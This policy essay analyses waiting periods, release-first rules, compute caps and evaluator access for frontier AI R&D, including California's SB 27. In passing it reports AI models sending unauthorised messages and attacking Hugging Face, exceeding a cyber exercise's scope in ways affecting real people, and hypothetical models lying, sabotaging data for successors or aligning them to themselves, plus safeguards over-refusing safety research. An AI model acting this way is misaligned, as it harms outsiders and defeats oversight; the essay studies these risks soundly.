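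Suppose AI became so good at research that a company could train a better model almost instantly, but the company had to wait before using each new model to build the next. A 14-day wait would allow at most about 26 generations of models a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. Training takes time too, so the real numbers would be lower. The limit matters most if AI research becomes very fast, although a single generation could still be a dangerously large improvement.

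Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as experimental and a small first step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) contrasts it with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, and attributes the shorter wait to competitive pressure. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

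Fourteen days is enough for some useful testing. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for the same length of time, ten business days. But evaluators would need access from the first day, and some problems take longer to understand. At OpenAI, more than six weeks passed between the first signs of unauthorised messages in late May and the attack on Hugging Face.

A fixed waiting period also ends regardless of what the tests find. If evaluators discovered on day 13 that a model had lied about its experiments, Anthropic's commitment wouldn't by itself stop the company from using the model for AI R&D on day 14. Anthropic might well wait longer, but it would be deciding whether to delay its own research. A release-first rule would extend the delay if the company thought the problem made the model unfit for the public. A waiting period combined with a risk assessment could also extend the delay, without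 requiring release.

Anthropic has also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay let Anthropic assign more staff to monitoring its models and protecting its systems. It also helped the company repair more than 18,000 security problems of its own. If Amodei isn't satisfied by January, he says, he will extend the delay. OpenAI has taken a similar step with its next flagship model, according to Deutscher.

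Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. If the pause on releases outlasts the delay to internal use, staff could have new models months before the public does. *Beware delaying public deployment* warned against delaying release without also slowing internal work. Anthropic is slowing both, but its 14-day commitment doesn't synchronize the two delays.

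Amodei writes that no one should trust self-regulation by big technology companies as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would write the waiting period into law. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, with Bonta's support. The bill would also limit the share of a company's computing power that can go to AI R&D. Both measures would start on 1 April 2027, but the bill leaves the length of the wait and the computing limit blank.

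SB 27 applies to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and his colleagues strongly support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors on it.

The waiting period begins when a company last changes a model's weights. Until it ends, the company may only train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or run it for safety and security work. The company can't use the model to automate frontier AI R&D, or use its outputs to materially improve the design or training of frontier models.

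This wording partly settles how to treat a safety tool that also helps with ordinary research. A company could use its new model to write a monitor for training runs, but not if the monitor also materially improved the training process. Lifland and colleagues think the definition is good but may need to be more specific for the state to enforce it.

Lifland and colleagues' biggest objection to the bill is that its waiting period doesn't apply to models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. Training methods are improving so quickly that a new model below this limit could already be better than older, larger models that have completed a wait of several months. A company could keep training small models and use each one for AI R&D immediately. Brinton's rule has no size limit, so the company would have to release those models first. But the bill could also prevent this without requiring release,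 by dropping the exemption, as Lifland and colleagues recommend.

Starting the wait at the last change to the weights, rather than at release, could also matter. Suppose a company finishes its main training on day 0, keeps adjusting the model's safeguards until day 40, and releases it on day 45. With a 90-day wait, it could use the model for AI R&D on day 130, only five days earlier than under Patel's rule. But it might be able to keep an internal copy unchanged from day 0 and use that on day 90. The public would then be testing a somewhat different model from the one the company's researchers use.

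The bill would also require monthly public reports on companies' models and how they divide their computing power. From July 2027, California's emergency services office could limit the pace of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum amount of computing power for safety.

Federal law could override some state rules. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would impose a three-year block on state laws specifically regulating AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when the California bills came out. According to Mowshowitz, the separate FRONTIER Act would require companies nationwide to report on the risks of internal use, but would permanently override state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed.

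### Allowing release or requiring it

SB 27 would allow but not require a company to sell a new model during the waiting period. That alone might encourage some companies to release models sooner, since a company that can't yet use its newest model for AI R&D might as well earn money from it. A company could still prefer secrecy, especially if it feared that rivals would train their own models on the new model's outputs.

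Customers might also be able to use the new model for AI R&D before its developer could. Lifland and colleagues point out that startups could do this immediately, and worry that the big developers would eventually get the results. A company could prevent this use by blocking AI research in its public model, as Patel suggests.

Allowing release is better than requiring it when a model needs more work on its safeguards. Suppose a company wants another 30 days to stop people from getting the model's help with biological weapons. Under Patel's rule, its researchers would also get the model 30 days later. Under SB 27, the company would lose 30 days of sales but no research time, unless the safeguard work changed the weights of the model its researchers were waiting for. The same advantage applies to a limited release like Project Glasswing.

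The two approaches also differ when a government blocks a release. Under a release-first rule, an order like the one against Fable would stop the required period or prevent it from starting, but it would not affect SB 27's waiting period. SB 27 would have the advantage here if the order concerned jailbreaks, but if it concerned deception, the state would need another way to stop the research, such as the power Amodei proposes.

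A longer wait would reduce the difference between the two approaches for models that companies do sell. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested letting companies use a model for AI R&D only after perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. If a company released a model fifteen weeks after training it, the public would have been using it for more than five months before the company could use it for AI R&D. That is longer than Patel's 90 days, even though nobody required the release.

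Nine months would also be a much more severe restriction. At 29 index points a year, the frontier would advance by almost 22 points in that time, compared with about 7 in 90 days. Lifland and colleagues consider the added severity partly an advantage, because it would delay when AI becomes capable enough to sabotage research and align the next model to itself.

Only a release-first rule would keep a permanently secret model out of AI R&D. This matters most when the company doesn't trust the model's aims, since waiting 90 days or nine months doesn't solve that problem. A waiting period therefore needs to be combined with another check on the model's aims, though not necessarily public release.

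### Limits on computing power

SB 27's computing cap restricts how much AI R&D a company can do, whichever models it uses. The company would have to keep its training, experiments and research agents within a fixed share of its computing power. It could use the rest to serve customers or do safety work.

Lifland and colleagues think the cap and the waiting period complement each other. The cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would matter more once AI does most or all of the research. A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months in the model that Gould and Bostock used.

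To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the newest model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the previous model makes it 1.4 times as fast. Making researchers use the previous model would slow them down by only about 7 percent. If the newest model later made research 20 times as fast and the previous one 10 times, the same restriction would halve their speed. A strict computing cap would slow them down in both cases, because they could run fewer experiments.

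A cap set as a share of computing power is weak because it lets research grow with a company's total supply of chips. If the limit is 50 percent, a company that doubles its supply can double its research and still comply. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon had mixed feelings about SB 27 because it uses fractional caps, although he supported other parts of the bill.

Lifland and colleagues' August proposal would have left even less room for AI R&D. One version required companies to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power running models for outsiders and at least 25 percent on safety work, most of which they would have to publish. That would have left at most 5 percent for everything else, including AI R&D.

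The 70 percent requirement resembles a release-first rule because it makes companies serve the public. But a company could meet it with an older model while using its newest one in secret. A release-first rule would prevent that, but unlike the 70 percent requirement, it wouldn't limit how much computing power a company could put into AI R&D once it had released the model. The two rules could therefore work together.

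The same post suggests that a better system might eventually regulate risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate how dangerous a company's work was, and the government would set a maximum. A company could then move faster when it had good evidence of safety, whether or not it had released the model. The post gives the example of a limit of 1 percent existential risk per month, which would allow about an 11 percent risk over a year. It describes this approach as ideal if a government can do it well, but more vulnerable to incompetence or bad intentions because the assessments are subjective.

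## Whether public release would make companies more transparent and accountable

Outsiders can't check an assessor's judgement about risk if the evidence for it stays inside the company. Patel expects public release to alert the public and governments because they would have access to the models. But people who know a model exists may not be able to examine it, and even those who examine it thoroughly may have no way to hold its developer accountable. Public release mainly helps with examination, and how much it adds to accountability depends on who acts on the results.

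### How release could lead to accountability

People can learn that a model exists even if it hasn't been released. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model, which it called Model 2, was slightly better overall than Mythos 5 and available only to staff. Anthropic disclosed it to the public about a month later in a risk report, which SiliconANGLE covered on 14 August in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

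Readers can easily dismiss a description of a model, though. If an employee posted that an internal model was massively speeding up research, many readers would assume this was hype, because they have already read so much hype about AI. A sceptic who can buy access to the model can test it on a hard problem.

After a release, anyone who can pay can test the model without asking the company's permission or showing it the results first. Testers have much less freedom before a release. Some now get days to study a model where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, and they often have to share one connection with a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

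Test results can then reach the press and officials, sometimes within days. The government moved against Fable three days after its release, following the Amazon researchers' report on its safeguards. By then Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for fifteen weeks without any such order. The case also shows a weakness of accountability through publicity, because officials reacted to a fault that was easy to demonstrate but that Anthropic considered minor. It would be much harder to demonstrate that a model was subtly biasing its own company's research.

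Release also triggers some legal duties. California's SB 53 requires a company to publish a report when it releases a model, and outsiders can compare that report with the model itself. Without such a law, a company can release a model without publishing any documents about it. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before it published its safety test results, and that OpenAI never published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for GPT-4.1. During those weeks, customers were using Gemini, but outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested it for dangerous capabilities.

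Release could also make companies more accountable through lawsuits, because a customer harmed by a released model usually has a record of what the model did and can take it to court. But a company can also be sued over a model it hasn't released. California is suing OpenAI over an attack by a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Release mostly increases the number of people who might be harmed and who could recognise the cause. Lawsuits are therefore an uncomfortable argument for the rule, because someone has to be harmed first.

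### Patel's forecast that the gap will widen

A release-first rule would add little to transparency if companies would release their best models promptly without it, but Patel doubts that they will. He expects the downsides of releasing a model to grow and the benefit to the company to shrink.

Preparing a release takes people and time away from research, and each lost week sets a company back further as research speeds up. Patel also expects releases to become unpopular. He thinks AI is a year or two from automating some white-collar jobs from end to end, though he notes that the labour data shows no sign of this yet. If every release threatened another group of workers, companies might fear a government crackdown that they could avoid by keeping their models private.

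He argues that a company would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a bit more of today's AI. In a passage that AdamYedidia quotes, Patel supports this by saying that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10 percent in the first half of the year. Patel adds that more than 70 percent of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

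Both figures come from a leaked letter to investors in the investment fund Situational Awareness, and the 70 percent is the fund's estimate. Anthropic treats information about its computing as commercially sensitive, so there may be no firmer public figures until a law like SB 27 requires them. If the letter is right, Anthropic's own use of Claude rose within months from at most a ninth of its customers' use to half of it. That is a large increase, but customers would still account for most of the use. A company can also devote most of its computing power to research and still release every model it makes.

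*Model access for third-parties*, a post from June 2026, uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to illustrate how much more a fixed delay could matter as progress accelerates. The table shows how many times faster AI makes software research for people with the newest model and for people with older ones.

| Date in the forecast | Newest model | Three months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
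| June 2028 | 2.8 times | about 2 times | about 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

In this forecast, a three-month delay gives staff an advantage of 1.4 times in June 2028 and about 20 times eleven months later. The forecast assumes an extremely fast acceleration, and according to the post, the table probably overstates the gap because many outsiders work on subjects where AI helps less than with software. The prediction that the advantage would grow is therefore more believable than the specific figures.

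It is less clear that the delay before release will grow. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after it finished pre-training the model, so long delays are not new. That delay mattered less because GPT-4 could do little research by itself.

Companies also have strong reasons to keep releasing models, because they need revenue and a successful product attracts investors and employees. A commenter on the June post asked how a company could keep its revenue growing exponentially without selling better models. Another replied that it could keep improving smaller models, partly by distillation (training them on a stronger model's outputs), and never sell the largest one. Investors might accept private demonstrations instead of a public release.

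The post's author put the chance that Mythos's generation would be the last on general sale at perhaps 10 percent, but thought it more likely than not that companies would not widely release superhuman AI researchers before reaching superintelligence. Anthropic has since released several newer models and then paused general releases. The pause could be the start of what Patel fears, or an ordinary safety delay that ends in a few months. Patel's forecast of a growing capability gap therefore has better support than the fear that releases will stop.

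### Five ways outsiders lose access

*Model access for third-parties* is mainly about people outside the companies who are trying to make AI go well, such as safety researchers, auditors and grantmakers. It argues that giving them the best models could be worth more than having ten times as many of them. It lists five ways they could lose access, starting with the most serious. The table's last column applies the narrow form of a release-first rule.

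| How outsiders lose access | Would the rule prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The company never releases the model, or gives it only to other partners | Yes, if the company wants to use it for AI R&D |
| The company releases the model months after staff get it | Partly, since staff could still use it early for other work |
| The public version has safeguards that staff don't face | No |
| The model costs too much, or usage limits are too low | No |
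| Only staff can use techniques such as fine-tuning to get more out of the model | No |

The rule targets the two problems the post's author considers worst. But it could worsen the problem of safeguards, because Patel would let public models refuse frontier AI research.

The author did not expect safeguards to matter much and hadn't seen safety researchers complain about them, but several then did so in the comments. One wrote that cyber safeguards had been a huge problem for research on controlling untrusted models. Another, who does conceptual and strategic research at the institute Forethought, reported that Fable blocked this work fairly often, even when asked only to review documents. These are anecdotes from the model's first weeks, and Anthropic has since adjusted its safeguards, but they came from the people best placed to examine it.

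Refusals to do AI R&D are a particular problem for evaluators. According to one commenter, Apollo Research did not have a version of Fable without these refusals. OpenAI, however, gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions for its evaluation before release. A METR employee wrote that always having to work under Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring AI R&D. A release-first rule could address this by requiring companies to give vetted evaluators a version with few safeguards, as the EU's Code of Practice is already supposed to do.

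The public might not find out what evaluators can use. Commenters disagreed about whether METR should keep quiet about any special access. One thought silence was sensible because companies might share less if every other organisation asked for the same access. Another thought it was clearly bad for evaluators to bar themselves from raising the issue in public.

Public release also usually gives outsiders a model they can use, but far fewer of the tools for studying it. A researcher who wants help with programming needs little more than a customer gets, but one who wants to know why a model lies may need to train it further, look at its internal workings, or write the beginning of its answer and see how it continues.

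Neither Patel's nor Brinton's rule sets a price, so companies could charge absurdly high prices that would make even ordinary use difficult. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* leaves the same problem open for access by rivals. The June post's optimism that charities could spend billions of dollars on AI depends on companies charging no markup.

### What a public version leaves hidden

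In August, Britain's AI Security Institute described tests in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

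The institute, a government tester with special access, found the problem by running the model without Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Customers who gave Fable the same task would probably have been refused, so they wouldn't have learned what the model does when it is allowed to continue. The result shows that safeguards can hide a fault in the underlying model. The other test conditions were also unusual, so it doesn't show how often Mythos misbehaves in everyday work at Anthropic.

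A main claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that external use is unlikely to lead to a catastrophe through misalignment, compared with internal use. If that is right, customers are examining the model in the setting where it is less dangerous.

Customers can't learn how a company uses a model internally by using the model themselves. They can't count the agents working on the company's next model, see what those agents have permission to change, or check whether anyone reads the monitors' alerts. OpenAI had monitors but hadn't turned them on for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Nobody could have discovered that by using Sol, and the public would have needed information about the company's procedures.

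In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose ways to get such information without a release. They want companies to publish how far they have automated AI R&D, how they manage the risks, what incidents they have had, and more of the science behind AI progress. This would partly restore an older norm, since OpenAI published detailed information in 2020 on how it had built GPT-3. They would leave most of this disclosure voluntary and limit legal requirements to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

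Some federal bills would cover part of companies' internal use. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal-only models with a demonstrated ability to materially speed up AI research. Incident reports and risk summaries under these bills would go to the government, though, and the FRONTIER Act would make the summaries confidential, so the public might still know very little even if officials were much better informed.

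### What METR saw and what the public saw

METR's reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026 are the best available evidence on whether inspectors see more than users do. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of its Risk Report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

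Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Customers could hardly have found this out, since they don't interact with the monitors on Anthropic's own staff and agents. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

For the November assessment, METR kept a small team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny reports that the team took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team still lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models.

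The most revealing difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report concerns how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

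The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

Prompt public release would have given outsiders some of this information. If every new model had gone on sale as soon as staff got it, anyone could have run benchmarks and plotted how fast the scores were rising. But to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI, they would also have needed information about the company's staff, computing power and working methods. METR had such information and was still substantially uncertain about how much AI had contributed.

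The public, however, got METR's conclusions without much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose this and to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have agreed with METR's.

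In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic defends this division of labour and announces that a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access. Some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. This arrangement is reasonable when the evaluators know how to judge what they see.

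Cotra doubts that anyone knows this well enough yet. She argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could simply verify, so evaluators have to use judgement, and the field can't develop safety standards if that judgement is opaque. Publishing the evidence would let other researchers dispute an evaluator's reasoning and perhaps improve it. The November assessment, which came six weeks after her essay, had the weakness she describes, although METR was open about what was missing.

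Evaluators may also hold back to preserve their access. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot, that it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It had also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Customers who test a public model have much less reason to be tactful, but they also have far less information about the company to report.

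### Access for researchers and small public copies

A company could let selected researchers use its models without releasing them to everyone. *Beware delaying public deployment* guesses that this would lose most of the benefits of a public release. That is convincing for public awareness, because voters and journalists learn little from a model they can't try. Researchers who want to keep their access may also keep quiet about the model's faults, and the group will use it for fewer kinds of work than the public would.

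The guess is less convincing for research on misalignment. If the ten thousand outside researchers in the AI Futures Project's earlier proposal could use a model with few safeguards, they might learn more about how it behaves in AI R&D than hundreds of millions of customers whose version refuses to do such work. They could also get access before a release, or even during training. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, favours earlier tests because "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He thinks a clever misaligned model could already do damage during training or internal tests.

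Another proposal would require large AI companies to publish small "analogue" models. A company would distil each one from its largest model and train it in much the same way. Anyone could download, inspect and retrain the small model, while the large one stayed private. Researchers could study the small model in ways that customers of a public model usually can't, and the company would need little extra data or equipment. Supporters point to research in which safety methods developed on small models also worked on frontier models.

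A method that works on both models is useful, but it doesn't prove that the large one is safe. For example, the large model might sabotage a dataset only when it can work out that the data is for its successor. The small copy might never work this out, and would then behave well in every test. Studying the small copy also wouldn't show what the company's agents are doing with the large model. Analogue models could make outside safety research much better, but Patel's rule would at least let people test something close to the model that is about to help build the next one.

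## Whether the rule would slow AI development or speed up the race

Both safety researchers and competitors would use a newly released model, and some competitors would use it to build their own models. A release-first rule would slow the company that made the model, because its researchers would have to wait to use their best tool, but it might speed up its competitors.

Mythos gives a rough idea of how far the balance could shift. The table shows when Anthropic's researchers could have started using the model for AI R&D, compared with outsiders. It assumes that no rule would have changed when Anthropic's staff first had the model or when Fable was released, and that outsiders could use Fable for AI R&D from its release.

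| Rule | Anthropic's researchers could start |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 105 days before outsiders |
| 14-day waiting period | 91 days before |
| 90-day waiting period | 15 days before |
| Brinton's rule | The same day |
| Patel's rule | 90 days after |

Patel's rule would have given a rival such as OpenAI three months with Anthropic's newest model before Anthropic's own researchers could use it. The rule would stop a company from using a model to build that model's successor, but it doesn't obviously stop a competitor from using the model to build something else. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes waiting periods that apply only inside a company from "uniform" ones that also apply outside it. A uniform 90-day ban on using a new model for AI R&D would remove the rival's advantage, but someone would have to monitor how millions of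 customers used the model. Patel's answer is to let public models refuse to help with frontier AI research.

### How long a waiting period delays progress

The most detailed estimates of delay come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, but they are for waiting periods that don't require external release. Lifland used the model to estimate how much later AI would fully automate AI R&D and could automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

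| Waiting period | Full automation of AI R&D | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The last column fits the others well, but it isn't independent confirmation, because an error in the group's model would affect all three.

For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's proposal would probably exempt small improvements, so the real delay would be shorter. For the 14-day wait, Lifland assumes that a company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress. All his figures are medians of wide distributions.

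They also depend on when that period begins. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that full automation of AI R&D will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Full automation here means roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. One of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, has a median of May 2027. SB 27's waiting period would start on 1 April, so on his forecast it could affect only the last few weeks of research before that point, and most of its effect would come afterwards.

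Other people get very different dates. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures model to treat one part of research judgement as much harder to automate. AI researchers have to judge whether a result from a small experiment will hold up at scale, and whether the experiment measured anything worth having. The second skill is harder to train because it is hard to score. If AI improves at both skills equally fast, the model predicts the automation of nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. If AI improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast, the predicted date is February 2029.

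That assumption alone shifts the date by 20 months, at least four times the delay Lifland estimates from a 90-day wait. The estimated delay may still be more reliable than the dates, because it is the difference between two forecasts that share most of their errors.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts forecasts of this kind. He compares the length of tasks AI can complete according to benchmark trends with the length OpenAI and Google measured on real work inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the trends overestimate the length 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast of full automation next spring, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI already speeds up research, since a model can save researchers a lot of time on tasks of an hour or two. If progress is slower than Lifland expects, a wait would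 probably delay each new model by less, but more models would come before the milestone, so the total delay could be longer or shorter.

Amodei wrote in his first essay on pacing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even on Lifland's figures, none of these waits would provide that much time. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals wouldn't either. A limit on computing power might do more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping the share used for AI R&D at 15 percent would gain about a year.

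### Why six 90-day waits don't add up to 540 days

Multiplying the number of models by the wait for each gives a simple but possibly misleading estimate of the total delay. If AI development is six models away from some dangerous level of capability, and each model has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, the estimate is 6 × 90 = 540 days, or about a year and a half.

Häggström calculates the total delay from Anthropic's 14-day wait. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, and gets 6 × 14 = 84 days, which he finds pitiful. In an earlier essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50.

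Häggström says he is being optimistic, because he assumes no progress happens during the 14 days. But the researchers keep working. They can use the previous model, which has already finished its own wait, and do some of the work themselves. Training can also continue. annawang exempted it from the proposed period of safety testing, partly because a ban on training would create an "overhang", a stock of improved methods that the company could apply all at once when the ban ended.

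A wait therefore costs only the difference between working with the newest model and working with the one before. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each model when its researchers always have the newest one. If the previous model lets them work at a fraction *r* of that speed, a wait of *L* days delays the next model by

*L* × (1 − *r*) days.

With a 90-day wait and *r* = 0.8, researchers do 72 days' worth of work during the wait. They do the remaining 48 days' worth with the newest model and finish on day 138, so the delay is 18 days.

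| Speed during the 90-day wait | Delay per model | Delay over six models |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 9 days | 54 days |
| 80 percent | 18 days | 108 days |
| 50 percent | 45 days | 270 days |
| 0 (research stops) | 90 days | 540 days |

The figure of 540 days is correct only if research stops completely. Lifland and his colleagues infer from METR's estimates that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast in late 2026. If the company's researchers worked without any AI for 90 days, they would still go at 1/1.7, or 59 percent, of that speed. This would delay each model by about 37 days, or six models by a total of a little over seven months. The delay would be much shorter if the researchers could use the previous model.

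As research speeds up, *r* should fall, because each model will be a bigger improvement on the last. This is probably why Lifland's longer wait delays the automation of white-collar work more than the automation of AI R&D. The formula also stops working if a company can build a new model in less time than the wait. Researchers would then have to use a model from several generations back, and the waits would start to limit progress directly.

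Delaying a single training run achieves even less. Lifland's model predicts that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pre-training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the delay. The company's researchers can spend the six weeks improving the methods they will use in the run.

Häggström's 84 days is therefore more than twice what the AI Futures model gives for a 14-day wait, although the two figures have different end points. His main complaint, which doesn't depend on the number, is that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait he recommends unless OpenAI and other competitors have to do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. A law that applied to the whole industry would remove Amodei's reason for waiting only 14 days.

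### What a release condition would add

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the delay from a rule that also requires public release. In AdamYedidia's description of Patel's rule, the waiting period starts only at release, which suggests a longer direct delay. If the company in the example above released each model 45 days after training it, its researchers would wait 135 days instead of 90. If they worked at 80 percent speed during the wait, the delay would rise from 18 to 27 days per model, and from 108 to 162 days over six models.

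The work of releasing a model would slow research further, which Patel considers good for humanity. Companies already do most of this work for the models they sell, so the rule would add delay mainly for models they would otherwise keep internal.

Public release could also speed up research. A company can spend the revenue from a released model on chips, and it learns how the model performs on real work. ronbodkin quotes Tom Reed's argument that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will become available only when companies deploy AI throughout the economy. If that is right, a lack of such data might slow a company that developed its models in secret, and a release-first rule would push it to gather that data.

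The effect on other developers could be larger. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that they can use a released model to automate their own research, or train their models on its outputs. This brings powerful AI closer and reduces the leading developer's lead. It says the benefits of release outweigh this cost, but presents this judgement as a guess.

A lagging company that works faster speeds up the frontier only if it overtakes the leader or frightens the leader into going faster. Whitfill, in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how overtaking might happen. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A "fast follower" could then use GPT-8 to build a GPT-9 without spending anything to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Under Patel's rule, the follower could begin 90 days before OpenAI, unless the public version of GPT-8 refused to help.

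Whitfill asks whether a company could legally or technically stop its model from helping competitors. Much of AI research is ordinary programming, statistics and debugging, so a model that refused all of it would be useless to many customers. A model that refused only obvious requests, such as designing a large training run, would still give a trailing competitor plenty of help. How much the rule would speed up competitors therefore depends on which requests companies train their models to refuse.

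### Whether companies would race less

Brinton expects the race to become less intense if the gap between companies' internal and public models shrinks. A company that can't see what its rivals have may assume they are further ahead than they are, and a public release would correct that. But a release could also alarm a rival that had thought it was winning, or persuade investors to give the whole industry more money.

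The rival-access proposal uses a hypothetical example to explain the incentive to automate AI research. Google DeepMind specialises in science and Anthropic in coding. DeepMind's Gemini gets an A for science but only a B− for coding. Anthropic builds a Claude that gets an A− for coding, then uses it to build another Claude that gets an A+ for science. Anthropic beats DeepMind at its own speciality because an AI that is good at building AI gives its owner an advantage in everything. On this argument, any company that doesn't automate its research will lose to one that does.

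Now suppose that Anthropic has to let DeepMind's researchers use the coding model as soon as its own staff do. DeepMind has better data on scientific work, so it can combine this data with Claude's coding to build a better scientific model than Anthropic can. Anthropic paid for the coding model, but DeepMind has benefited more from it. Both companies now have a reason to spend less on automating research and more on things they don't have to share, such as data. These incentives could slow AI development even without a mandated slowdown.

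The proposal's author admits that the rule would probably speed up AI development in the short term, because companies that had fallen behind would get back into the race. A slowdown by agreement would also become harder, because more companies would have to agree. Companies would still want excellent coding models, since customers pay so much for them.

That last admission limits the argument considerably. A model needs many of the same abilities to automate AI R&D as it does to be a useful coding product, so a company that stopped trying to automate its own research might still build much the same model for its customers. The argument works better for abilities that are valuable inside an AI company but hard to sell, such as choosing which experiment to run on a frontier model.

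How much of the argument applies to a release-first rule depends on whether public models refuse to do AI research. Under Brinton's rule, if public models could do AI research, every competitor would get the tool on the same day as its developer. That would remove much of the reward for building it, but it would also help companies that are behind catch up. Under Patel's rule, if public models refused AI research, those companies would get little direct help. But after 90 days the developer would be the only company with a version that could do such work, so the rule would only delay the reward. Patel's version is therefore better at slowing research directly, while Brinton's is better at reducing the incentive to race.

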